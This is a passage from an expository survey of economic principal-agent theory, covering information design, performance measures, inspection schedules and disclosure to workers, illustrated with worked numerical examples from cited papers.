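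Babichenko and colleagues imagine a planner who can choose any information structure, meaning the probability of each signal after each action, but doesn't control pay. The principal then picks the contract that is best for her, and the agent picks the action that is best for him. In the simplest version, both are risk neutral and payments can't be negative. The agent can also refuse to work, and then neither earns anything.

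Suppose the agent chooses between a cheap action, which costs him 1 and brings the principal an average income of 2, and a costly action, which costs him 3 and brings her an average of 6. The surplus (income minus cost) is 1 for the cheap action and 3 for the costly one.

In the example, no signal can reduce the principal's profit below 1, because she can always ignore it and pay a flat wage of 1 for the cheap action. The agent can't end up with less than zero, because he can refuse the contract. Babichenko and colleagues prove that these are the only limits on the planner. Some signal will induce an action with income r and cost c whenever r − c ≥ max{w₁, 0}, where w₁ is the surplus from the least costly productive action. The average payment for that action can then be anything from c to r − max{w₁, 0}, which is 3 to 5 for the costly action in the example.

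Two signals, high and low, are enough to produce any payment s in this range. The high signal always follows the costly action, and it follows the cheap action with probability

p = 1 − (3 − 1)/s,

where 3 − 1 is the difference between the two costs. For a payment of 4, p is one half. The principal pays 4 after a high signal and nothing after a low one. The agent then gains 4 − 3 = 1 from the costly action and 2 − 1 = 1 from the cheap one, which is just enough to make him willing to choose the costly action.

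| Chance of a high signal after the cheap action | Action the principal induces | Average payment | Principal's profit | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Costly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | Costly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Costly | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3/5 | Costly | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7/10 | Cheap | 1 | 1 | 0 |

False high signals make the cheap action more attractive, so the principal has to pay more for the costly one. They have no effect while p is below 1/3, because she must pay 3 anyway to get the agent to accept. When p is above 3/5, the costly action would require a payment of more than 5, so she gives up on it and the agent loses everything he had gained. At exactly 3/5 she is indifferent between the two actions, so a planner who favours the agent would be wise to keep p slightly below 3/5.

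The same method works if the agent has many actions. The planner treats every action that takes more effort than the target like the target, and every action that takes less effort like the easiest one. The agent never chooses any of these other actions, since he could earn the same pay with less effort. The planner then only has to distinguish the target from the easiest action, which takes two signals.

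In *Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party*, the planner maximises a measure of social welfare. If the measure is the sum of the two parties' gains, any payment from 3 to 5 is equally good. If it is the product of their gains, or the smaller gain, the planner should give each party 1.5. This requires a payment of 4.5, so the low-effort action should lead to a high signal five times in nine. A measure based only on how unequal the gains are is a poor guide on its own, because it ranks an equal division of a small surplus as high as an equal division of a large one.

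The agent's share depends on the wage floor. If the principal could fine him, with p at one half she would pay him 3 after a high signal and charge him 1 after a low one. Either action would leave him with nothing on average, so he would be willing to choose the costly one. The planner could still decide which action the agent takes, but couldn't give him any of the surplus.

If the agent is risk averse, the planner can also waste surplus. Suppose his utility from a wage w is √w, the two actions still cost him 1 and 3 units of utility, and they bring the principal 4 and 20. If she could see his action, she could get the costly one for a flat wage of 9. If instead she sees only a signal that is high 75% of the time after the costly action and 25% of the time after the cheap one, she has to pay 16 after a high signal and nothing after a low one, or 12 on average. The agent's average utility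 from pay is 3, which only covers his effort. The extra 3 in average pay compensates him for the risk of a false low signal.

### When the agent chooses the measure

Babichenko and colleagues let the signal depend directly on the agent's action. Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, study a model in which the agent designs the signal but can only garble output, which already depends partly on luck. He commits to a performance measure, the principal offers a contract based on it, and he then chooses his effort. The agent is risk neutral and his wage can't be negative.

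Suppose a project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the agent works, which costs him 10, and succeeds half the time if he idles. If pay depends on success, a bonus of 20 is enough to make him work. The principal keeps 80, and the agent gains 10.

The agent can do better with a test that passes every success and also 60% of failures. An idle agent then passes with probability 0.8, so working raises his chance of the bonus by only 0.2, and the bonus has to be 50 to get him to work. The principal is left with 50, the same as she would expect from an unpaid, idle agent. The agent gains 40, the entire benefit of his working.

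The principal receives the output, so she may well know that a project failed even though it passed the test. Mahzoon and colleagues assume that she must still base pay on the agreed measure. If she could base it on success instead, the agent's advantage would disappear.

With several effort levels, each output has a z-value against each alternative to the effort the agent wants to make, so we can plot each output as a point, with one axis for each alternative. Garbling averages the points, so every signal the agent can create lies inside the shape formed by joining the output points. The z-values of his signals must also average to zero. Mahzoon and colleagues prove that he can produce any convex shape with a finite number of corners, as long as it lies inside the output shape and contains the origin.

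The principal responds by choosing how to spread her expected payments over the signals, which amounts to choosing a point inside the agent's shape. If the target e* is the most costly effort, and the point has coordinates ℓᵢ, inducing the target costs her

max over i of [c(e*) − c(eᵢ)]/ℓᵢ.

All the coordinates must be positive, since otherwise some alternative would be at least as well paid as the target.

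This picture shows why the agent needs only two signals. Suppose he has designed a measure with many signals, and the principal's cheapest way of inducing the target effort is point b. He can replace the measure with two signals, one at b and the other on the far side of the origin, along the line from b through the origin. The principal can still choose b, so the target effort costs her the same as before. The line between the two signals lies inside the old shape, so no other effort has become cheaper, and she still wants the target effort. The argument requires a risk-neutral agent, because otherwise the cost would also depend on how his pay varied between signals.

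One of their examples has three outputs and three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 15% | 75% | 1.65 |

Hard work produces the largest surplus, 1.35, compared with 1.3 for moderate work. But if pay can depend on output, the principal prefers moderate work. She can induce it by paying 1/3 for an output of 2, which costs her 0.15 on average. Her profit is then 1.25, and the agent gains 0.05. Inducing hard work would cost her about 0.49 and leave her with 1.16.

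Under the agent's best measure, an output of 2 always passes, an output of 1 passes about 37% of the time, and an output of 0 passes about 66% of the time. Zero passes more often than 1 because it is twice as likely under hard work as under moderate work. Hard work now costs the principal 0.85 and moderate work 0.65. She is willing to choose hard work, which leaves her with 0.8, the same as if she paid nothing and let the agent idle. The agent gains 0.55.

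The agent's measure improves efficiency because the difference between the two payments, 0.2, now equals the difference in his cost of effort. The principal used to settle for moderate work to leave the agent less rent. With the new measure, asking for less than hard work doesn't save her any rent.

The agent can achieve this whenever the point with coordinates [c(e*) − c(eᵢ)]/G lies inside the output shape, where e* is the first-best effort and G is the extra output that e* produces compared with idling. Mahzoon and colleagues show that this condition holds if output reveals effort almost perfectly. Precision matters because the agent can add noise to the output data but can't remove it.

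In another example, the condition fails and letting the agent choose the measure is wasteful. Output lies between 0 and 1 and is below x with probability x^(3e), where e is effort and costs e²/2. The best measure for the agent is a pass mark at 0.45. The table, calculated from the same model, compares this measure with a contract based on output itself.

| Basis for pay | Effort | Principal's profit | Agent's gain | Total |
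|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.353 | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.452 |
| Agent's pass mark | 0.273 | 0.345 | 0.068 | 0.413 |
| First-best | 0.491 | – | – | 0.475 |

The principal can only approach the figures in the first row, by offering an enormous bonus for output very close to 1. Choosing the measure earns the agent about 0.005 and costs the principal about 0.045. (Mahzoon and colleagues print 0.1048 as the agent's bonus, but this is his average pay. The bonus is about 0.22. Their figure for first-best effort, 0.4708, should be about 0.491.)

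Mahzoon and colleagues suggest that bargaining power could explain why American football contracts tie pay to many detailed measures, while contracts in England's Premier League often use coarse ones, such as whether a player reaches a certain number of goals. European clubs may compete harder for players, which would give the players more say over the measure. The researchers call this a casual observation, and the sports also differ in what can be recorded. A better test would compare players in one sport who have different amounts of bargaining power.

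### Informing an outside audience

A signal can motivate an agent who has no contract with the audience that sees it. Boleslavsky and Kim (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard*, add an agent to the persuasion problem. His hidden effort affects the probabilities of the states, and his reward comes from what the audience does after seeing the signal.

Their opening example applies the numbers from the prosecutor example to a school that wants a firm to hire its student. The firm hires anyone whose chance of being skilled is at least 0.5. A student who works is skilled with probability 0.3. If the student would work regardless of how the school graded, the school would give a good grade to every skilled student and to 3/7 of the unskilled ones.

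But a student who shirks is certain to be unskilled, and work costs 0.2 if a job is worth 1. Let g be the chance that an unskilled student gets a good grade. Working is worthwhile only if

0.3 + 0.7g − 0.2 ≥ g, or g ≤ 1/3.

The school must therefore inflate grades less, and the student's chance of a job falls from 0.6 to 0.533. The firm benefits, because a student with a good grade is now skilled with probability 9/16 instead of 1/2.

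False good grades weaken the student's incentive to work, just as false high signals weaken the agent's incentive in Babichenko and colleagues' model. In that model, the principal responds with a larger payment, so the agent gains. The student can't gain this way because the value of a job is fixed. If the grades are too generous, he stops working and the firm stops hiring.

Coarse grades can also strengthen incentives. Suppose students can be poor, fair or excellent, and the firm would reject a student it knew to be fair but would hire one who might be fair or excellent. A student who shirks has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being poor, fair and excellent, and a student who works has probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If grades reveal each student's level, working raises the chance of a job by 0.3. If fair and excellent students get the same grade, working raises it by 0.5.

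When the audience has only two actions, as in these examples, the sender needs only two signals. As in ordinary persuasion, merging signals that lead to the same action doesn't change what the audience does, so the agent's reward and effort stay the same. Boleslavsky and Kim show that with more actions, the sender may need one more signal than there are states, whereas persuasion alone never requires more signals than states.

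For example, suppose a student's chance of being skilled equals his effort e, which costs him 1.5e². His pay is proportional to the firm's belief that he is skilled, while the school cares only about whether this belief reaches 0.5. These results are calculated from Boleslavsky and Kim's model:

| Beliefs that the grades produce | Student's effort | Chance that the belief reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
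| 0 and 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.345 |

The top grade gives the student a reason to work, and the middle grade lets the school help some unskilled students. If the firm could observe effort, the student would choose an effort of 0.33 whatever the grades revealed, and the school would drop the top grade. A firm that only breaks even on students with a 50% chance of being skilled would then gain nothing from the grades. The firm is therefore better off not seeing effort, even though the student works harder when effort is observed.

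### Paying someone else to investigate

In Boleslavsky and Kim's model, the sender controls the signal and hidden effort affects the state. In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, no one can affect the state, and the hidden effort goes into producing the signal. The principal can't see which investigation her intermediary (such as a credit rating agency or a consultant) chose, so she can pay only according to what the receiver does.

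A flat fee is enough to induce the investigation the principal wants if the intermediary's own payoff from the receiver's action always equals the principal's plus a constant. Otherwise, the principal may be unable to induce that investigation at any price.

Suppose the prosecutor hires an investigator who has no stake in the verdict and whose work costs him 1 for each bit of information. As before, the judge starts with a belief of 0.3 and convicts at 0.5. If the prosecutor offers a bonus of 0.74 for a conviction, the investigator chooses an investigation that produces beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5 with equal probability. However large the bonus, he never raises the judge's belief above 0.5, because that would take more effort without earning him more. A prosecutor who wanted convicted defendants to be guilty with probability 0.9 couldn't achieve this with any payment based on the verdict.

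The investigation that produces beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5 costs the investigator about 0.15, and his expected bonus is about 0.37. If his pay has no floor, the prosecutor can charge him the difference of 0.22 in advance. With a floor of zero, he would keep the 0.22 as rent. In general, a principal who can set any fees only has to cover, on average, the cost of the information and the intermediary's outside option, minus any benefit the intermediary gets from the receiver's action.

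### Whose interest does a coarse signal serve?

Two signals are often enough in these models, but for different reasons:

| Designer | Why two signals can be enough | Who benefits from the coarse signal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Only one alternative to the target action has to be deterred | Whichever party the planner favours |
| Agent | A risk-neutral agent's incentives depend only on an average of the z-values | The agent, usually at the principal's expense |
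| Sender with an outside audience | The audience has only two actions | The sender, and sometimes the agent |
| Paid investigator | Finer distinctions cost him effort and earn him nothing | The investigator, and the principal if she cares only about the verdict |

A principal who designs the signal herself uses coarse categories to save on monitoring, so we can't tell from the number of grades whose interests a pay scheme serves. In the example with the cheap and costly actions, a two-grade test that passes the cheap action a third of the time gives the principal the whole surplus, while a two-grade test that passes it three fifths of the time gives her no more than the cheap action would.

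A change in the cost of processing data may reveal more about who designed the signal. In Li and Yang's model, the principal grades performance at least as finely when processing becomes cheaper. But an agent who chose a coarse measure to increase his pay has no reason to accept a finer one, however cheap it is.

The frequency of false passes is also some evidence of who influenced the test, but its interpretation depends on whether the wage floor binds. If the floor binds, false passes increase the agent's rent, so a very lenient test suggests that he had some influence over it. If the floor doesn't bind, the principal may choose a lenient test herself, as in Frick and colleagues' model.

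## When can occasional reviews replace continuous monitoring?

A firm that controls its own test must also decide how often to act on the results. In most of the models so far, the agent chooses his effort once. If the work lasts many periods, he chooses it in each one, and the principal can judge each period separately or wait and judge several together.

### Judging three periods together

Suppose effort costs the agent c in each period. Each period produces a signal, which is bad with probability 1/4 if he works and 3/4 if he shirks. Both parties are risk neutral, and the only available penalty makes the agent lose something that nobody else gains.

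Penalties of this kind are necessary when only the principal sees the signal, because she would report a bad signal every time if she could keep the fines. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2007) studies this problem, and the working-paper version (Fuchs, 2005) gives the example of baseball teams that fine their players but give the money to charity. Dismissal also destroys value, because it ends a relationship that was producing a surplus.

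If the principal judges each period separately, a penalty of 2c after a bad signal is just enough to deter shirking, since shirking raises the chance of the penalty by 50 percentage points. An agent who works still gets a bad signal a quarter of the time, so the expected loss from penalties is c/2 per period, or 1.5c over three periods.

Suppose the principal waits until the end of the third period and imposes a penalty of 32c only if all three signals are bad.

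| Periods in which the agent shirks | Chance of three bad signals | Expected penalty | Cost of effort | Total cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/64 | 0.5c | 3c | 3.5c |
| One | 3/64 | 1.5c | 2c | 3.5c |
| Two | 9/64 | 4.5c | c | 5.5c |
| Three | 27/64 | 13.5c | 0 | 13.5c |

The agent gains nothing by shirking once and loses by shirking more often, so he is willing to work throughout. The total loss over the block is only c/2, the same as the loss in a single period before.

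The saving doesn't come from the penalty being rare, because it has to be larger in the same proportion. It comes from using one threat three times. Shirking in any of the periods triples the chance of the same penalty, so an expected loss of c/2 is enough to deter shirking in all of them. With p and q for the chances of a good signal with and without effort, a block of n periods needs a penalty of

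c / [(p − q)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

and loses c(1 − p)/(p − q) on average, whatever n is. If a working agent never gets a bad signal (p = 1), nothing is lost even when the principal judges every period separately, so there is no reason to wait.

Fuchs proves that the best contract imposes the penalty only after the worst possible record, because the agent has less reason to work in a period if a penalty can still follow a good signal in that period. Less extreme rules still reduce the loss. If the principal penalises any block with at least two bad signals, a penalty of about 5.3c is enough to deter shirking, and the loss per block is about 0.83c, which is more than c/2 but well below 1.5c.

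The idea of reusing a penalty comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). In its model, partners see only noisy signals of each other's effort, and they punish bad signals by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts them all. If the partners could see each other's actions, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between choices of effort, and faster reporting of the signals would all be equivalent. With noisy signals, a lower interest rate helps cooperation, but faster reporting can make it harder to sustain.

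In both models, signals are free and accumulate in every period. The principal gains by waiting to act on them, not by saving on monitoring costs.

### What a block review requires

The agent must not see the signals during the block. If he saw each one as it arrived, he would stop working after a good signal in the first period, because the penalty of 32c could no longer happen. He would continue only as long as every signal had been bad, and would therefore work in about 1.3 of the three periods on average. Fuchs proves that, without discounting, any informative message to the agent during the block makes the best contract unworkable.

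In many jobs the agent can partly judge his own results. Chan and Zheng (2009) study an agent whose self-evaluation is correlated with the principal's evaluation, and find that the loss rises with the correlation. Under their best contract, an agent who improved over time is paid more than one who got worse, even if both had the same number of good evaluations. This keeps an agent motivated when he believes he has started well.

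Longer blocks also require larger penalties. In the example, each extra period multiplies the penalty by four, so a block of five periods needs a penalty of 512c and a block of ten needs more than 500,000c. If the principal can punish only by dismissal, the penalty can't exceed the value of the relationship. Fuchs therefore considers an agent who receives a fixed wage equal to his expected output. At the end of each block, the principal dismisses him with some probability if every signal was bad, and otherwise starts a new block with a clean record. Because the wage leaves her no profit, she gains nothing by lying about the signals.

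The next table applies his formulas to the example, assuming that work produces a surplus of c per period after subtracting the cost of effort. The discount factor is today's value of one unit received one period later.

| Discount factor | Longest possible block | Chance of dismissal after an all-bad block | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 period | 44% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2 periods | 60% | 74% |
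| 0.99 | 3 periods | 40% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 5 periods | 57% | 90% |

Patience helps because it makes the job more valuable and dismissal a stronger threat. Fuchs proves that the share approaches 100% as the discount factor approaches 1, but it rises slowly here. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, the principal can't wait longer than five periods.

Discounting causes a problem only when the size of penalties is limited. Without a limit, a principal with a discount factor of 0.9 would raise the penalty for a block of three from 32c to about 39.5c, and the expected loss, valued at the start, would still be c/2. With a limit, impatience is a problem because it both increases the penalty she needs and reduces the value she can threaten to destroy.

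Fixed blocks are also somewhat wasteful, because the principal discards the old record whenever a new block begins. Fuchs shows that the best dismissal rule generally depends on the entire history. Under this rule, replacing a bad signal with a good one in any period never makes dismissal more likely. The rule is hard to calculate because the agent learns something about his record just from still having a job.

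A principal with two agents may not need blocks. She can promise a fixed prize each period to the agent with the better signal, with a coin toss settling ties. In the example, shirking lowers an agent's chance of winning by 1/4, so a prize of 4c is enough. The principal pays the same prize whoever wins, so she has no reason to lie about the signals, and the scheme destroys no value. As Fuchs notes, the agents might still collude or undermine each other's work.

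### Random or scheduled inspections

Collecting a signal often costs money, as when an inspector has to visit a restaurant or a school. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask when a regulator should inspect a firm. In their model, the firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random times at a rate λ. Effort makes an improvement more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the firm's income depends on its reputation. An inspection makes its current quality public.

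Effort today pays off only if its effect lasts until the next inspection. If T is the time until then, r is the interest rate and k is the cost of effort, the firm makes full effort if and only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ k(r + λ)/λ.

The left side is the average weight the firm puts on the next inspection. It is 1 if an inspection is about to happen and close to 0 if the next one is far off.

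Let r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 per year, and let k = 0.45, so the right side is 0.5. With scheduled inspections, the regulator has to visit every 0.69 years. The firm's incentive is just strong enough right after a visit and twice as strong as necessary right before the next. With random inspections, which are equally likely at every moment, an average of one visit per year keeps the incentive just strong enough at all times. In present value, the random visits cost as much as 10 immediate inspections, and the scheduled visits cost as much as 13.9.

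A regulator may also want to know the firm's quality for its own sake, for example to direct students to better schools. A random visit soon after the last one is then a poor use of money, because quality has probably not changed. Varas and colleagues show that the best policy in general gives each firm a "holiday" from inspection after each visit. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times. With a half-year holiday in the example, she inspects 65% of firms when it ends and the others at an average rate of one visit per year. This costs as much as 11.6 immediate inspections. If she cares mainly about information, she should extend the holiday and inspect every firm when it ends, which is a scheduled review. If she cares only about incentives, there should be no holiday.

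In this model, the only advantage of inspecting less often is that it costs less. The regulator could also get full effort by inspecting constantly, and would lose nothing by doing so if inspections were free. In Fuchs's model, by contrast, waiting is better even when the data are free.

Here too, the regulator has to commit to inspections she would later prefer to skip. Varas and colleagues suggest that a regulator who oversees many firms could make this commitment by inspecting a fixed share of them each period.

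### What the inspection can reveal

The advantage of random visits depends on what an inspector can find. Suppose an inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked, and he loses his job if he has. Once he has shirked, he has no reason to start working again, so the principal only has to deter continuous shirking until the next visit.

Suppose the agent gets 1 per year if he works and 3 if he shirks, and the interest rate is 10%. The table shows the cost of the cheapest policy of each type, in units of the cost of one immediate inspection.

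| Type of job | Scheduled | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Effort doesn't affect how long the job lasts | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Work leads to a discovery, which ends the job, at a rate of 10% per year | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Shirking leads to an accident, which ends the job, at a rate of 10% per year | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If the agent and the principal discount future inspections in the same way, randomizing the inspection date changes neither how well inspections deter shirking nor how much they cost. If shirking may cause an accident, an agent who shirks may be gone before a distant inspection, so some chance of an early one deters him more. If work may lead to a discovery, an agent who shirks is more likely to still be there on a distant date than one who works, so a fixed date is better.

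Scheduled visits can also be best when the agent reports his own failures. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a firm has to achieve and maintain compliance with a rule, and to admit when it is not complying. The principal can obtain the highest possible compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals. She suspends inspections while the firm reports a problem, because she would learn little beyond what the firm has already disclosed.

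### Rare bad news

The inspectors in these models can choose when to look but not what kind of evidence to look for. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) lets the principal choose both at every moment, with stronger evidence costing more. The wage is fixed, so the principal can motivate the agent only through decisions about his future employment.

If the principal always wants effort from an employed agent, her best policy is to watch for a single kind of bad news and dismiss him as soon as it arrives. Let λ now be the rate at which a working agent generates this news, and L the number of times more often it arrives if he shirks. If the job is worth W to him and effort costs k per year, the policy has to satisfy

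λ(L − 1)W = k.

The left side is the extra risk of dismissal from shirking, multiplied by what he would lose.

Suppose k is 1 and the job is worth 5. Bad news that is three times as likely if the agent shirks must then arrive about once every 10 years when he works. If the job becomes worth 8, the principal could use news that is six times as likely if he shirks and arrives only once every 40 years when he works. Wong shows that under the best policy, as long as no bad news arrives, the job becomes more valuable to the agent and the news becomes more precise and less frequent. Its frequency falls so fast that the agent has some chance of never losing the job, and he still works throughout.

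This happens because monitoring has a drawback besides its expense. The agent learns about his prospects from any signal that affects his future, and he can use that knowledge to choose when to shirk. As the job becomes more valuable, he learns more about his prospects from each signal, so the principal is willing to pay for more precise signals in order to send fewer of them.

The principal in this model monitors continuously, although news is rare, and her spending on monitoring eventually rises. The result therefore doesn't support replacing continuous monitoring with occasional checks. In the partnership model, more frequent signals can do harm because the partners can't choose what the signals contain. Wong's principal can make the signal in any period uninformative, so she never loses from shorter periods. If perfect evidence were free, she would use it all the time and never dismiss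 a working agent by mistake.

Wong also considers a principal who can keep the agent on without requiring effort. Good news can then earn him tenure, meaning a permanent job in which he no longer has to work. The best policy starts with a trial period of fixed length and takes one of four forms:

| What the principal looks for during the trial | What happens if she finds nothing by the end |
|---|---|
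| Bad news, which leads to dismissal | The agent gets tenure |
| Good news, which leads to tenure | The agent loses the job |
| Bad news | She looks for both kinds of news from then on |
| Good news | She looks for both kinds of news from then on |

In the first two forms, the agent is either tenured or dismissed by the end of the trial, as in the "up-or-out" systems of universities and law firms. The best form depends on the costs and benefits of effort, employment and monitoring.

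Wong points to a 1981 study by Mincer and Jovanovic, which found that people are less likely to leave a job the longer they have held it. The model predicts this for dismissals, but so do theories in which workers gain experience or gradually find jobs that suit them. A more specific test would be whether the evidence behind dismissals becomes stronger as employees stay longer.

The kind of news the principal should look for also depends on what she can choose in the model. When the agent expects little from the job, the principal in Dai and colleagues' model looks only for evidence of work, while Wong's principal looks for bad news and accepts weak evidence so that the news can arrive often. Dai and colleagues fix the frequency of news and allow only conclusive evidence, so bad news can't arrive often enough to motivate an agent with little to lose.

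### Choosing the date of a single review

*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* studies a simpler arrangement, in which the principal makes one payment on a date of her choice and bases it on the whole record up to then. One example is a health insurer that can't see how much a patient exercises but receives weekly measurements of weight. A later date gives the insurer more data, but the patient values a later payment less. If the patient's weekly discount factor is 0.95, a payment after 10 weeks must provide about 1.67 times as much utility as an immediate one to have the same effect. The best date balances this effect of delay against the value of the extra data.

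In that model, the agent chooses high or low effort at the start and can't change it. The result therefore doesn't show that one late review would motivate a patient who can exercise for a month and then stop. Fuchs's calculation allows the agent to shirk in any combination of periods, but it assumes that he can influence the record only through effort. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) drops this kind of assumption by letting the agent reshape the evidence the principal finds, while she chooses over time what to look for and how intensively.

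## What should the agent be told before and during the work?

The principal may have information the agent would like, such as how much his effort matters or how well his work is going. What he knows affects how large a bonus he needs to put in effort, so she has to decide what to tell him as well as what to pay him.

### Facts about how productive effort is

Suppose a risk-neutral salesperson bears a cost of 1 if he works, and the bonus for a sale is 2.5. The market is strong or weak with equal probability, and only the principal will learn which. Working raises his chance of a sale by 0.6 in a strong market and 0.2 in a weak one. If the principal says nothing, he expects working to raise his chance by 0.4, which is worth 1 to him and just covers his cost, so he works in both markets. If she reveals the market, he works only when it is strong, because working in a weak market earns him only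 0.5.

With a bonus of 2, the agent won't work if the principal tells him nothing about the market, because effort is then worth only 0.8 to him. She can recommend effort always in a strong market and with probability q in a weak one. Working gains him 0.2 in a strong market and loses him 0.6 in a weak one, so the obedience constraint is 0.2 ≥ 0.6q, and q can be at most 1/3. At q = 1/3, he works two thirds of the time, compared with half if she reveals the market.

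Not telling the agent whether the market is strong or weak can also reduce the wage bill. Suppose he makes a sale with probability 0.2 in either market if he idles, wages can't be negative, and the principal wants effort in both markets. The bonus he needs is 1 divided by the effect of effort on the probability of a sale, so he needs 1.67 in a strong market and 5 in a weak one. These average 3.33, but an agent who doesn't know the market needs only 2.5.

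| What the agent knows | What pay depends on | Bonus for a sale | Average wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market | Sales and the market | 1.67 if strong, 5 if weak | 1.67 |
| Nothing | Sales only | 2.5 | 1.50 |
| Nothing | Sales and the market | 3.33 if strong, 0 if weak | 1.33 |

In the last row, the principal hides the state of the market from the agent while he works but uses it to set his pay afterwards. A sale in a strong market is better evidence of effort than a sale in a weak one, so she pays only for sales in a strong market.

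Saying nothing about the market keeps the principal from matching effort to it. If a sale is worth only 4 to her, effort in a weak market costs more than it produces. She should then tell the agent whether the market is strong or weak and pay a bonus only when it is strong, which raises her profit from 1.07 to 1.33.

### When pay can depend on the state

Curello, Lyu and Zhang (2024), in *Complete Contracts under Incomplete Information*, study this trade-off when effort and the state vary continuously. In one of their examples, a platform hires an influencer to promote a product in a livestream. The platform can predict the audience size beforehand, and everyone can see the actual size afterwards. Their main theorem is that if pay can depend on the actual state, the principal should never reveal the state fully in advance.

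If the agent knows the state, each state has its own incentive constraint and its own price of incentives, λ, which usually differs between states. If he knows only that the state is one of two, a single constraint covers both, and the principal can shift incentives to the state where they are cheaper. But the agent's effort must then be the same in both states.

Curello and colleagues show convincingly that, for a risk-neutral agent with a floor and a cap on his wage, dividing the states into some finite number of equal intervals and revealing only the interval is better than revealing the state. If the principal reveals only that the state is one of two neighbours, she can move the whole bonus to the better one, which saves an amount proportional to the gap between them. The agent can no longer match his effort to the state, but the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the gap,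 so it is smaller than the saving when the states are close enough.

In the paper's numerical example, success is worth 100 to the principal. Compared with revealing the state and asking for the same effort in every state, silence saves her 0.82 in wages, while matching effort to the revealed state gains her 0.43. Silence is therefore better than full disclosure, but only by about half a per cent of her profit. The contract is also extreme, since it pays 100 for success in roughly the best 3% of states and nothing otherwise.

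Curello and colleagues extend the theorem to risk-averse agents without a wage floor, but their 2024 proof omits the cost of the extra risk the agent bears when the principal shifts incentives between states. This cost grows with the square of the amount shifted. With it included, the most the principal can save is also proportional to the square of the gap between the states, so the saving may be less than the loss from mismatched effort. If the agent is almost risk neutral, the principal loses very little in any state from being unable to observe effort. Full disclosure can then be best, because it lets her match effort to the state.

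Curello and colleagues find that when pay can't depend on the actual state, full disclosure is best if two conditions hold: the principal's profit under full disclosure rises faster and faster as the state improves, and the productivity of effort rises more and more slowly. The first condition fails for a principal who wants the salesperson to work in both markets, and she pays less if she discloses nothing. Catonini and Stepanov, in *On the optimality of full disclosure*, give a condition based directly on the two parties' payoffs, and show that full disclosure is best under assumptions common in principal-agent papers.

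Curello and colleagues predict that firms will produce less information in advance when contracts can depend on the state afterwards. For example, a firm that can adjust bonuses for market conditions at the end of the year has less reason to forecast those conditions for its staff at the beginning.

### The principal's own decisions

The productivity of the agent's effort sometimes depends on the principal's own actions. In December 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery set up a $38.7 million bonus pool for selected employees before its board had chosen between selling the company and splitting it up. *Contracting and Disclosure of Managerial Actions* (Kawamura, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which the principal decides what to disclose about her own action.

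The principal chooses between actions A and B. In the numerical example, effort costs the agent 0.5. It raises the chance of a success, worth 1 to the principal, by 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B. Action B also gives her a private benefit of 0.4Z if the agent idles and 1.4Z if he works, where Z is random with an average of 0.5. She commits to a bonus and a disclosure rule, then learns Z and chooses her action. The agent's pay can't depend on what she tells him.

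Kawamura proves that the best rule is one-sided whenever the principal uses both actions and the agent sometimes works. Under this rule, the principal always recommends effort after A and sometimes after B. If she instead recommended it 80% of the time after A and 20% after B, she could raise both rates, to 100% and 25%. If she still chose A as often as before, the recommendation would be equally good evidence of A, and the agent would work more often. But she would actually choose A more often, because the extra effort is worth more to her under A when Z is near the borderline, and this would make the recommendation more persuasive.

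| Disclosure | Chance of recommending effort after B | Bonus | Chance that she chooses A | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 0.56 | 86% | 0.427 |
| Partial (best) | 29% | 0.64 | 58% | 0.467 |
| None | 100% | 2.5 | 0% | 0.400 |

The government that advised a firm on investment used a rule of the same form, but it couldn't affect how often the market was good. Here the principal chooses B more often when she expects effort under it, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence that she chose A. She then has to raise the bonus, which makes A less attractive to her. If she chose A 86% of the time regardless of the effort she expected, a bonus of 0.64 would motivate the agent without any disclosure. Because her choice does depend on expected effort, she can recommend effort after only 29% of B choices, and the arrangement fails above about 36%.

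Partial disclosure has a second equilibrium, in which the agent ignores every recommendation, the principal always chooses B, and her payoff is only 0.2. Kawamura assumes that the better equilibrium occurs. A principal who isn't confident that it will may prefer full disclosure, since an agent who knows she chose A will work no matter how often she chooses it.

If the principal could commit in advance to how her action depends on Z, full disclosure would be as good as any other rule. In the example, commitment would raise her payoff to about 0.66. Full disclosure is also good enough if pay can depend on what she tells the agent, because she can then offer a different contract for each action.

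### Feedback during the work

The principal may also learn interim results during the work. Fuchs's block reviews relied on hiding these from the agent. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico had shown in 2002 that hiding them is better whenever the principal wants the same effort after every interim result, because telling the agent adds incentive constraints.

Their argument assumes that pay can depend on an interim result that the agent hasn't seen. Chen and Chiu (2011), in *Interim Performance Evaluation in Contract Design*, assume instead that the principal can base pay on the result only if she discloses it at the time. In their model, the agent is risk neutral and his wage can't be negative.

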